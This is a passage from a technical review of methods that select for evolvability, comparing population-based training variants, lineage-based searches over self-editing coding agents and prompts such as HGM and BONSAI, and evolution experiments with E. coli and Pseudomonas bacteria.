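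The bias also appeared in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues tuned one learning-rate schedule to minimise the loss after 100 steps and another to minimise it after 20,000. At step 20,000, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times higher, though the difference in classification errors was less drastic. These experiments adjusted the learning rate by gradient descent instead of selecting among networks, but the bias comes from judging a rate by its early results, which PBT also does. The same short-term judgement makes self-adapting searches take short steps on ridges.

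### Measuring how fast a network improves

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) introduces FIRE PBT, a method that selects some networks for how fast they improve. It assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one that improves faster will end up better. The hyperparameters have to be similar because cutting the learning rate would itself produce a burst of improvement.

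In the two-direction example, the network that kept the high learning rate is slightly behind after 10 steps. If copies of both networks then train for 10 more steps at the low learning rate, the copy of the high-rate network reaches a loss of 0.96, while the other copy reaches 1.01. The high-rate network had made more progress in the gentle direction, but noise in the steep direction had hidden it.

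FIRE PBT divides the networks into subpopulations. The first runs ordinary PBT and selects on current scores. The second selects networks whose weights improve quickly when trained with the first subpopulation's hyperparameters. A third can prepare weights for the second in the same way. Extra workers called evaluators measure how quickly the weights improve.

1. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in the second subpopulation and the hyperparameters of the best network in the first.
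2. It trains the copy and regularly records its score.
3. The program smooths the resulting curve and finds where it reaches the same score as another evaluator's curve.
4. From that point, it compares the best scores that the two copies reach in an equal number of steps. The original network's fitness is the sum of these differences over all the other evaluators.
5. If the copy improves significantly faster than the best network in the first subpopulation (p < 0.01), that network takes over the copy's weights.

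FIRE PBT selects directly for evolvability, measured by how fast a copy improves in further training. Unlike Evolvability Search, which discards its test offspring, it can keep a successful copy and continue training it.

Dalibard and Jaderberg tested the method on ImageNet, a large image classification task, and tuned only the learning rate. They ran each method five times, then trained a new network from scratch with the learning-rate schedule each run had found.

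| Method | Workers | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 76.6% |

PBT began cutting the learning rate early in training, as the theory predicts. FIRE PBT did better even with fewer than half as many workers, so its advantage did not come from extra computation. But FIRE PBT only matched a schedule that people had already found. An experiment with 50 workers takes about 50 times as much computation as one training run, so the method is most useful when nobody knows a good schedule.

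Dalibard and Jaderberg also used reinforcement learning to train two robots, Ant and Humanoid, for 6 billion steps. FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher scores than PBT and random search on both robots, but these results come from only three runs of each method.

### Waiting longer before selecting

FIRE PBT depends on early improvement predicting the final result. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong assumption and argues that "the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself". Its method, MF-PBT, trains four subpopulations of eight networks each in parallel, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The longer intervals resemble the isolation periods of a hierarchical evolution strategy.

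The subpopulations also exchange networks. If a network from a slower subpopulation outperforms a weak one in a faster subpopulation, the faster one copies its weights and hyperparameters. The slower subpopulation copies only weights from the faster one and combines them with the hyperparameters of its own best network, so it benefits from quick progress without copying a learning rate that is too low. When the team let hyperparameters move in both directions, results were worse on most tasks.

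Doulazmi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and a setting that encourages exploration for simulated robots in Brax. The table shows scores averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
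| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2d | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search on three robots after 50 million steps, but only on Hopper after a billion. On Walker2d, PBT led at 50 million steps but had almost stopped improving, while random search went on to double its score.

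Much of the benefit may come simply from waiting longer. The team also ran ordinary PBT with each of the four intervals, and most of the slower versions beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for Half-Cheetah. On each task, MF-PBT performed about as well as the best single interval or better, and it usually learned faster, so a user doesn't need to know the best interval in advance.

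PBT sometimes did worse than 32 independent networks even when Doulazmi and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters and let it copy only weights, so low learning rates were not the only problem. Repeated copying can fill the population with similar networks that are all stuck on the same behaviour, such as running on one leg in Humanoid. Larger populations did not reliably help, and PBT did worse on Humanoid with 64 networks than with 32.

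Doulazmi and colleagues did not test FIRE PBT, partly because it had no public code and the original paper left out important details. Their results therefore do not show whether waiting longer works better than measuring improvement.

### Greedy and less greedy selection under the same conditions

Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five versions of PBT and found that none was best overall. They tested the original method, FIRE PBT (using their own code), PB2, PB2-Mix and BG-PBT. The last three use Bayesian optimisation, choosing new hyperparameters with a statistical model fitted to earlier results instead of mutating the old ones at random.

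Better predictions can make selection greedier, because the model predicts which settings will raise the score by the next selection. Chebykin and colleagues showed that the Bayesian versions are guaranteed only to approach the results of the greedy schedule, although an earlier proof had seemed to show that they approach the best possible one.

Chebykin's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*, reports the experiments in full. On an artificial problem where the greedy schedule was also the best one, every version succeeded, but FIRE PBT was the slowest. On a second problem, which penalised any departure from a gradual decrease in the hyperparameter, FIRE PBT did best, followed by the original PBT, and the Bayesian versions did worst.

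The same order appeared when the team tuned the learning rates of image classifiers, using 22 networks and 50,000 training steps. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, BG-PBT lowered the learning rate fastest and performed best after about 5,000 steps. PB2 performed best after about 10,000 steps, and FIRE PBT performed best at the end.

FIRE PBT also needed a large enough population. It clearly outperformed the other methods on image classification with 22 or 50 networks, but not with eight, when it had two subpopulations of three networks each, plus two evaluators. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image task, it performed best when the team tuned only the learning rate, but only caught up with the other methods when they tuned five hyperparameters.

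Greedy selection did as well or better on simulated robots. After 150 million steps and 100 selections, BG-PBT scored highest on Hopper, and PB2-Mix scored highest on Humanoid, Pusher and Walker. FIRE PBT usually did poorly, although the differences between methods on Hopper and Humanoid were not statistically significant. FIRE PBT also needed about ten times as many evaluations, which noticeably slowed these experiments.

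Training length may explain why these robot results seem to conflict with the billion-step scores of Doulazmi and colleagues, which come after nearly seven times as much training. After only 50 million steps, Doulazmi and colleagues also found PBT competitive with random search. The range of permitted learning rates may matter too. Chebykin's robot experiments allowed only a tenfold range, from 0.0001 to 0.001, whereas the image experiments allowed a millionfold range, so greedy selection could do much less damage on the robots. Neither study varied training length and the learning-rate range separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

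The interval between selections also affected the results. On the image tasks, ordinary PBT improved when the number of selections in a run rose from 3 to 10, because it could try more learning rates. Its performance fell at 30 selections, when the horizon became too short. FIRE PBT's performance didn't fall until 100 selections. There was no clear pattern on the robot tasks.

### Lengthening the interval during training

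Trying several intervals and keeping the best multiplies the compute required. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) instead adjusts the interval within a single run. Its method, Iterated PBT, begins by selecting after every 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls or becomes too slow, it restarts the search and doubles the interval. The search can then exploit quick gains early and compare networks over longer periods later.

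At each restart, half of the networks receive new random weights. The others keep old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and with some noise added, which preserves part of what they learned but gives them a chance to leave a dead end. The method also uses earlier results to choose half of the new starting hyperparameters. It judges each earlier set by the best score reached by any descendant of the network that started with it, so it selects hyperparameters by the success of a lineage.

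The team ran Iterated PBT eight times on each of eight image and robot tasks, with a population of eight. It clearly outperformed the five older versions of PBT when their intervals were untuned. FIRE PBT came last, probably because its subpopulations were too small. The researchers then gave every older method its best interval for each task, which took four times as much computation as Iterated PBT. With this tuning, BG-PBT had a slightly higher average than Iterated PBT, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.50). Iterated PBT remained significantly better than the other four.

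Changing the interval was important to this success. In a further test on four tasks, restarting without lengthening the interval worked much worse than doubling it. No fixed interval suited every task, since selecting after 10% or 33% of training worked best on Humanoid and selecting after 1% or 3% worked best on Hopper.

### Greedy selection for language models

Selecting on current scores can also work well in expensive training runs. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, used this approach during reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tasks that require software tools. On all four benchmarks, populations of eight models outperformed eight independent runs with fixed hyperparameters and the same computing budget. When both methods started with poor hyperparameters on the puzzles, the independent models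 lost their early gains, while the population kept improving.

The method replaces models less readily than ordinary PBT does. It leaves the top three quarters of the population alone. If a model in the bottom quarter is moderately behind the best one, the method changes only its hyperparameters. If the gap is larger, it copies a stronger model's weights. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because validation scores are noisy and frequent copying reduces variety. The rule also gives slightly weaker models more time to catch up. To test whether a longer horizon would help further, one could run a second population with the same budget but longer intervals between selections.

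## Searching over programs, prompts and agents with language models

Random changes to a program's text nearly always break it, which is why Friedberg's search made no progress in 1959. A language model can make much better changes. In the searches that *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes, the model reads a parent program, reasons about how it works and proposes an edit, or reads two parents and combines their ideas. The search then scores the new program and adds it below its parent in a tree of programs. Researchers also use this method to improve prompts and coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, run commands and fix software.

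Always editing the best program can stall a search here too. In the circle-packing experiments of *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a search that used this strategy improved quickly and then levelled off, while one that chose parents at random, weighted by their scores and number of offspring, kept improving.

Testing a candidate is expensive. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), running one coding agent on 50 tasks cost about $6. Such searches often produce 100 candidates or fewer, so testing 200 offspring of each one, as Evolvability Search does, would be too expensive. But the search tree already holds the scores of every candidate's descendants, so a search can use those scores to judge parents without further tests.

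### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A coding agent that edits its own code could be evolvable because its code is easy to improve, or because it is good at improving code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (presented at ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's score on coding tasks is a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. Their method, HGM, instead evaluates an agent by the lineage it produces.

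The ideal measure is the expected success rate of the best agent in the lineage when the search ends,

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves and the maximum covers agent a and all its eventual descendants. CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and a clade is a biologist's term for a lineage. Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew the true CMP could act as a Gödel Machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs costs nothing. It does not cover estimates of CMP, which are all that a real search has.

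HGM's estimate pools the test results of the whole lineage:

estimated CMP(a) = S/(S + F),

where S and F are the total successes and failures of the agent and its existing descendants. The search then repeats these steps.

1. Create a new agent if the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. Otherwise, run another test.
2. To create an agent, draw a random success rate for every existing agent from a Beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + S) and τ(1 + F). The agent with the highest draw edits its own code.
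3. To run a test, make the same kind of draw using each agent's own successes and failures, and give the winner one more task.

This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling. The Beta distribution is wide when there are few results, so a little-tested lineage sometimes gets a high draw and another chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows as the budget is spent and makes the choices less random towards the end.

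Suppose two agents have each solved 4 tasks out of 10. The first agent's descendants have solved 26 out of 50, so its lineage has solved 30 out of 60. The second has no descendants. A search based on the agents' own scores would rank them equally. HGM would choose the second over the first about 30% of the time at the start of the search and about 5% of the time with a tenth of the budget left.

#### Predicting the best descendant

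Wang and colleagues compared HGM with two earlier systems. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always edits the agent with the best score so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) chooses parents at random but favours those with high scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that DGM also favours parents with few children.

After each run, the team recorded the success rate of each agent's best descendant in the finished tree. The table shows how well each system's score correlated with that success rate. SWE-60 is a set of 60 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in six languages. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose scores are based on more tests.

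| Score used to judge parents | SWE-60, weighted | SWE-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM: agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM: pooled lineage score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A lineage score could correlate with an agent's best descendant simply because it includes that descendant's results. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. HGM's figures therefore measure how well an agent's other branches predict its best descendant.

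This is good evidence that lineages differ in ways that an agent's own score doesn't capture, but it overstates how well HGM can predict when it chooses a parent. The correlations use the finished tree, which includes results that did not exist when the search made most of its choices. The adjusted score is also undefined for an agent with only one child, so it covers only agents that the search chose repeatedly. And an agent shares its best descendant with many of its ancestors, so the data points are not independent.

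Pooling relatives' results can also improve predictions without measuring evolvability. Relatives share most of their code, so their results help estimate how good an agent already is. Even if every agent were equally easy to improve, a pooled score based on 60 tests could predict later success better than an individual score based on 10.

#### Results on coding tasks

All three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. The table shows the agent each one selected at the end.

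| System | SWE-60 | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-60, HGM's agent solved 34 problems, DGM's 32 and SICA's 30. HGM's two-problem lead over DGM is smaller than the standard error of a score based on 60 problems, which is about six percentage points, or about four problems. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 exercises, of which the three agents solved 18, 16 and 15. After 360 tests on SWE-60, SICA ran into repeated errors and could make no further changes to itself.

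The systems also schedule their tests differently. SICA runs each new agent on the full set of tasks, while DGM starts with a small subset and moves to larger ones if the results are promising. HGM can stop testing a weak agent after a few failures and return to an older one. It also creates and tests agents in parallel, which accounts for at least some of the saving in processor time. Running HGM with the same schedule but choosing parents by their own results would isolate the effect of the lineage score.

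A longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems raised the agent's success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems outside this set, from a related benchmark, the improved agent solved 40.1%, against 34.8% for the starting agent. So the improvements carried over to new problems, but this run included no other selection rule for comparison.

#### Later tests by other groups

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran HGM with a newer language model and 200 tests. HGM improved the agent from 68.3% to 73.3% on SWE-60 and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot did not do clearly better than the starting agent on other software benchmarks. It scored 13.3% on one, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent, and 43.3% on another, compared with 41.7%.

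This confirms that HGM can improve agents, but Liu and colleagues did not run a fitness-only search on these benchmarks either. Their method keeps HGM's lineage score and changes how agents make edits. An agent can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage, instead of studying a single failed attempt. These better mutations raised the Polyglot score by another 15 points, to 93.2%, with the same rule for choosing parents.

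*Beyond the Node* (2026) uses similar lineage estimates to search for heuristics, which are simple procedures for problems such as planning a short route through many cities. It reports better results than population-based methods and an earlier tree search. Its tests of individual components used three runs per variant.

### Do agents inherit skill at editing?

HGM's long-term argument depends partly on agents becoming better at improving themselves and passing this ability on. *SelfSearch* (2026) measured how much this adds in a related system. In one version, the original agent made every edit, so changes to the code accumulated but the editor never improved. With a GPT model, this version's average success on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 percentage points lower than the full system's, and with a DeepSeek model it was 2.9 points lower. Evolved agents therefore seem to be slightly better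 editors than the original, and most of the difference between lineages may lie in the code they have accumulated.

A search can also select for editing skill directly. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) evolved a prompt agent, a language model that rewrites other agents' prompts. The search scored the prompt agent by whether its rewrites improved those agents' accuracy, so its fitness was the quality of its offspring. The prompt agent also rewrote its own instructions.

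Across five benchmarks, prompts from the evolved prompt agent averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a hand-written prompt. Two earlier methods whose optimisers do not evolve scored 70.4% and 71.3%. Evolving the prompt agent only on the task it would later face gave 74.1%, which was worse than evolving it on several tasks. The agent may have learned more general ways to improve a prompt from the varied training.

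### Changing only the selection signal

*BONSAI* provides the test that HGM lacks. It improves a skill, which is a document of instructions for a language model whose weights stay fixed. A second model mutates the document by rewriting it after reading the first model's mistakes.

Each document n has a validation score v(n), the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model solves with it. The search also calculates the lineage mean,

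Q(n) = (1/m) · Σ v(s),

where the sum runs over the document and all its scored descendants, m in total. Suppose one skill scores 30% and its two offspring score 20% and 22%, while another scores 26% and its offspring score 27% and 31%. Fitness-only search prefers the first skill, but Q prefers the second, by 28% to 24%.

Each iteration runs as follows.

1. Start at the root of the tree and move down, each time taking the child with the highest value of v + λ(Q − v) + c√(ln N(p)/N(s)). Here N(s) is the number of visits to the child and N(p) the number of visits to its parent. Stop at a document that has room for another child.
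2. Try the document on a batch of five to eight training tasks, and have the second model rewrite it.
3. Keep the new version only if it does better on the same batch. If it does, score it on the validation set and update the Q of all its ancestors.
4. If it does not, add one to the ancestors' visit counts but leave Q unchanged.

The search follows Q at λ = 1, where v cancels out, and the document's own score at λ = 0. The last term in step 1, which favours documents with few visits, is the same in both cases. The search finally returns the document with the highest validation score, regardless of its Q.

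The BONSAI team ran the search with both settings, keeping everything else the same, on three benchmarks, which involve editing spreadsheets, answering quiz questions and answering multiple-choice mathematics questions. The test scores come from tasks that the search had not used.

| Benchmark | Test score, following Q | Test score, following v | Difference in tasks | Best validation score, following Q | Best validation score, following v |
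|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 23.21% | 20.00% | 9 of 280 | 27.5% at iteration 95 | 20.0% at iteration 20 |
| Quiz questions | 79.00% | 76.86% | 30 of 1,400 | 77.5% at iteration 23 | 76.0% at iteration 13 |
| Mathematics | 64.91% | 57.89% | 4 of 57 | 75.0% at iteration 43 | 70.0% at iteration 16 |

The fitness-only runs stopped improving at iterations 20, 13 and 16, while the runs that followed Q went on to find better documents. The comparison also helps explain why BONSAI beat GEPA, an earlier method for evolving prompts. With λ = 0, BONSAI's average test score was 51.6%, about the same as GEPA's 51.8%, so the tree alone gave no advantage.

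But the team ran each setting only once per benchmark. If the two settings were equally good, following Q would still come out ahead on all three benchmarks one time in eight. The best validation scores differ by exactly three tasks on each benchmark. The team also didn't switch a stalled fitness-only run to Q, which would have tested whether Q can get a stuck search moving again.

The advantage might also depend on the budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites experiments on program evolution in which changing the budget could reverse the ranking of search strategies. It also cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

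#### What the lineage mean measures

BONSAI interprets a large gap between v and Q as a sign of a narrow peak, but it could also mean that the document's own score was lucky. The spreadsheet validation set has only 40 tasks, so a true success rate of 20% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The gaps in the spreadsheet run were not much larger, ranging from −6.9 to +8.9 points. Averaging over relatives would reduce this error even if no document were more evolvable than another. Using new tasks to rescore the documents with the largest gaps would help separate the two explanations, because a document on a true peak should keep its high score.

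Q also leaves out rejected versions, although they are offspring too. In the spreadsheet run, the search accepted only 31 of 131 proposed edits. Suppose 20 attempts to edit one document produce ten accepted versions, and 20 attempts to edit another produce two. If all the accepted versions and both originals score 30%, the two lineages have the same Q and the same number of visits. The search treats them as equally promising, even though edits to the first succeed five times as often.

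### Average or best descendant?

HGM is meant to find the best descendant but estimates an average, so it can undervalue a lineage that has a few exceptional agents among weaker ones. Suppose one lineage has ten agents that each solve 50% of tasks, and another has nine that each solve 40% and one that solves 90%. The second lineage contains by far the best agent, but if all agents have been tested equally often, its pooled success rate is only 45%, compared with 50% for the first.

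HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the nine weaker agents have had five tests each and the best one has had 55, the pooled rate rises to 67.5%. But the search first has to identify the best agent as good, and one new agent's results barely change the pooled rate of a large lineage. BONSAI counts every document once, so Q rises to reflect a successful document only as the search adds more good documents below it.

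Some searches score a program by its best descendant. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes a tree search that gives each program the highest score in its lineage, plus a bonus that shrinks with repeated visits. Taking the maximum suits a search that will keep only one program, but it rewards luck when scores are noisy. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of tree search for reasoning, therefore recommends averaging when a correct answer may be a lucky guess. For long plans, it recommends taking the maximum of averages, so that each option has several trials before the search picks the best.

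Valuing a program by its best descendant also gives a parent credit for its child's descendants, even though the search could edit the child instead. Every descendant of the child is also a descendant of the parent, so the parent's value is always at least as high as the child's, and the original program, at the root of the tree, always ties for the highest value. BONSAI avoids this by comparing only siblings as it moves down the tree.

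Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, report a case where crediting programs for their offspring misled a search. Organon is an agent that can rewrite its own search rules while it works. On ConvDiv, a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, the agent rated each program by the better of its own score and its best child's score. This kept a program that ran 1.13 times as fast as the standard version ahead of one that ran 2.85 times as fast, and led to the two worst results in that batch. The agent then cut the weight on offspring to 5%.

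The best program in that run reached a speedup of 5.93. But Organon made nine revisions during the run, and Ahmed and colleagues ran each task only once, so the effect of this change is unknown. The case shows that a good child is weak evidence for returning to its parent. The choice between them should depend on whether another edit to the parent is likely to produce a better program than an edit to the child would.

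Other Organon runs show the opposite risk, that of relying on current scores. In a cleaning-route planning task, three ancestors of the final best program scored worse than their own parents. In a database task, a program that the search had discarded was used as a parent only once, but its child was the ancestor of all the best later programs.

### Candidates without descendants

A new candidate has no descendants, so its lineage score depends entirely on its own tests, if it has had any. BONSAI scores every accepted document on the whole validation set, which gives it a starting value of Q = v. HGM's formula treats an untested agent as if it had one success and one failure. On Polyglot, where the final agents solved only 25–31% of tasks, this makes an untested agent look much better than those already tested. HGM uses the same assumption when choosing which agents to test, so new agents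 tend to be tested quickly.

Early results can still mislead. Fu and colleagues criticise HGM for drawing tasks at random, because an agent that happens to get easier tasks looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues describe another bias in their parallel version, where easy tasks usually finish sooner, so many agents succeeded on their first ten recorded tasks and then did much worse. This bias was barely noticeable after 50 tests per agent, but a budget of 800 tests is enough to give at most 16 agents 50 each, and HGM's rule creates about 55 agents.

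SIFT, by Fu and colleagues, gives all agents the same tasks and uses a language model to judge new agents before their task results arrive. The judge compares each new agent's code with that of up to ten of the strongest existing agents. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a ranking. SIFT chooses parents by this rank, their rank on the tasks and how often they have already been parents. Until an agent's own results arrive, SIFT uses the parent's score. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6 for running the 50 tasks.

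On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent with the highest score during SIFT's search solved 19 of 50 tasks. Over three runs of the full benchmark, it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred solved 18 of 50 tasks during the search and averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. A search without the judge selected an agent that averaged 29.2%.

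Each condition had only one search, but the judge's ranking also correlated with full benchmark scores across 20 agents (rank correlation 0.72). This shows that the judge can recognise agents that are already good, but not that it can predict which agents will have good descendants. Fu and colleagues give one example of such a prediction, in which the judge favoured an agent with a mediocre test score and that agent's child became the best in the run.

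Fu and colleagues also list HGM's 30.5% on Polyglot beside SIFT's 31.1%. The HGM figure does not come from a new test, since SIFT was scored on 225 exercises and no whole number of exercises out of 225 gives 30.5%. They did re-evaluate HGM's starting agent, which scored 20.0%.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, score each new agent by adding up the gains at each step from the original agent to the new one, and usually choose the parent with the largest total. They use this total because agents face different subsets of tasks, so their raw scores are not comparable. The total is available as soon as an agent has been tested, but it measures past progress, and lucky measurements can add up along the lineage. DarwinX therefore retests agents before using them to guide the search.

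A program's size may also predict whether edits will help. In an Organon run on a box-stacking problem, every redesign that produced a large gain started from a parent with at most about 27 kilobytes of code. Ten redesigns of programs of 28 kilobytes or more produced no gain. In response, the agent reserved 30% to 55% of its choices for compact programs, although the best final program came from small refinements to the main lineage.

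## Evolution experiments with bacteria and digital organisms

Searches over programs can choose parents using a record of every candidate's descendants. Bacteria evolve without such a record, and each cell multiplies according to how well it grows now. Experiments with bacteria can show whether evolvable lineages win without it and, if they don't, what an experimenter has to add.

### Bacteria that fell behind and then won

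In one experiment, researchers grew the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* for more than 50,000 generations and froze samples along the way. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived some early samples and tested them for five mutations already known to be beneficial. Four of the five had spread through the whole population between generations 1,000 and 1,500. At generation 500, many cells already carried two of these four, in the genes topA and rbs. The team called these cells eventual winners and the rest eventual losers, because the descendants of the rest later died out.

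The team picked two clones of each kind and measured their fitness by growing bacteria in competition. All four clones were 13–23% fitter than the original ancestor. But the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, and would have died out in about 350 generations if that gap had stayed constant.

To find out whether the winners had been lucky, the team started ten new populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations. The first beneficial mutations to spread raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' populations than in the losers', which would still have left the winners' populations about 4.5% less fit. By the end, random clones from the winners' populations were on average 2.1% fitter than those from the losers' (p = 0.024). Evolvability here means the fitness of a typical descendant after 883 generations, and measuring it after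 one beneficial mutation would have favoured the losers.

Part of the explanation is how two genes interact. TopA affects how tightly the cell's DNA is coiled, and spoT regulates many other genes. A spoT mutation that had spread in the original experiment raised the ancestor's fitness by about 9%. It was also highly beneficial in an eventual winner but had no significant effect in an eventual loser. The losers had a different topA mutation, next to the position that had changed in the winners. When the team put each version of topA into the ancestor, the spoT mutation kept its benefit with the winners' version and lost most or all of it with the losers'. The early leaders' topA mutation had therefore left them less able to benefit from a later spoT mutation.

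New spoT mutations appeared in six of the winners' 20 replayed populations and in none of the losers' (p = 0.02). The winners' other 14 populations had no new spoT mutation, so further interactions probably contributed. The winners did not mutate faster; four sequenced winner clones had gained 16 mutations, and four loser clones had gained 15.

A less fit strain would normally catch up somewhat with a fitter one. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern in microbes in which fitter genotypes have less capacity to adapt further. That pattern could explain why the gap shrinks, but it does not by itself explain why the less fit strain overtakes the other. The evidence still comes from two clones of each kind in one population, and not every descendant of a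 winner beat every descendant of a loser.

### Replacing lineages that fail to adapt

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made survival depend on adapting. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can switch by mutation between two types. One overproduces cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the broth. The other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each type creates conditions that favour the other, since the first provides the mat and the second uses up oxygen in the broth, which favours cells that can form a mat at the surface.

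1. Start a culture from a single mat-forming type and leave it for six days.
2. Spread a diluted sample on a plate and look for colonies without cellulose.
3. Start the next culture from one of those colonies, and after three days look for mat-formers.
4. If the required type is missing at either check, declare the lineage extinct and replace it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

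Each culture starts from one colony, so the other type has to arise by new mutation every time. Selection depends on whether a lineage produces at least one visible colony of the right type by the deadline, which is closer to selecting on the best offspring than on the average. This differs from the extinction events in Lehman and Miikkulainen's algorithm, where niches survived at random.

The team ran four metapopulations, each a group of eight lineages. In three of them, the descendants of a single lineage took over. Two of these three lineages took over after losing a DNA repair gene, which raised the mutation rate of the whole genome 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. The fourth metapopulation died out at the 48th switch. All four would have died out early if surviving lineages had not replaced extinct ones.

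#### How one gene became a switch

The remaining metapopulation lasted for 80 switches, and its overall mutation rate did not change. The team identified 548 mutations in 84 genes and worked out their order. They found that a fast-mutating stretch of DNA had developed in stages.

1. At first, the switches came from mutations in many different genes. Some of these routes were dead ends, because the next mutation could not undo the damage.
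2. Mutations then concentrated on one gene, pflu0185. Its protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so disabling the gene creates a mat-former and repairing it reverses the change.
3. The successful lineage collected 24 mutations in or just before this gene. Some weakened the protein, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often. By the end, the cell read it 30 times as often as the ancestor did.
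4. Frequent reading makes copying errors more likely. The rate of errors that add or remove a few DNA letters in this gene was now three times the ancestor's.
5. One such error duplicated a sequence of seven letters, GGTGCCC. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters garbled everything after them and disabled the gene.
6. The two identical copies could easily slip against each other during copying. This raised the error rate another 150-fold, and losing the extra copy repaired the gene. Adding two more copies also repaired it, because 21 extra letters make seven complete groups of three.
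7. With six copies, the error rate was more than 10,000 times the ancestor's.

Every mutation in the third stage immediately helped the cells carrying it by producing the type that the current culture favoured. The greater evolvability was a side effect of the particular mutation that happened to produce that type, and replacement then spread the lineages in which this side effect was useful.

Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had become mat-formers by another mutation (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12.9). As changes in copy number became the usual way to switch, extinctions fell from 26% of lineages per switch to 10%. If the rate stayed constant, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row would be 5% at the higher rate and 35% at the lower one.

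#### Costs and failures

Extinctions continued because cells sometimes stopped making cellulose by destroying the machinery for it, which they could not easily rebuild. Lineages that had gained many copies of the repeat also kept returning to a single copy. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the highest error rates were unnecessary because the cultures were so large and grew for so long.

They tested this by starting 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, using populations a thirtieth of the size and allowing only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those failed at the second. The lineages that had added copies survived. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. The stricter deadline selected for more evolvability, but it also eliminated most of the lineages.

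Fast switching also left cells more time to adapt in other ways. When cells lost their cellulose, 21% of the switches caused by a change in the number of repeats came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6% of those caused by another mutation. Two of these extra mutations together made the mat-forming type about 40% fitter, though another pair reduced its fitness by about 10% and raised the other type's by 5%.

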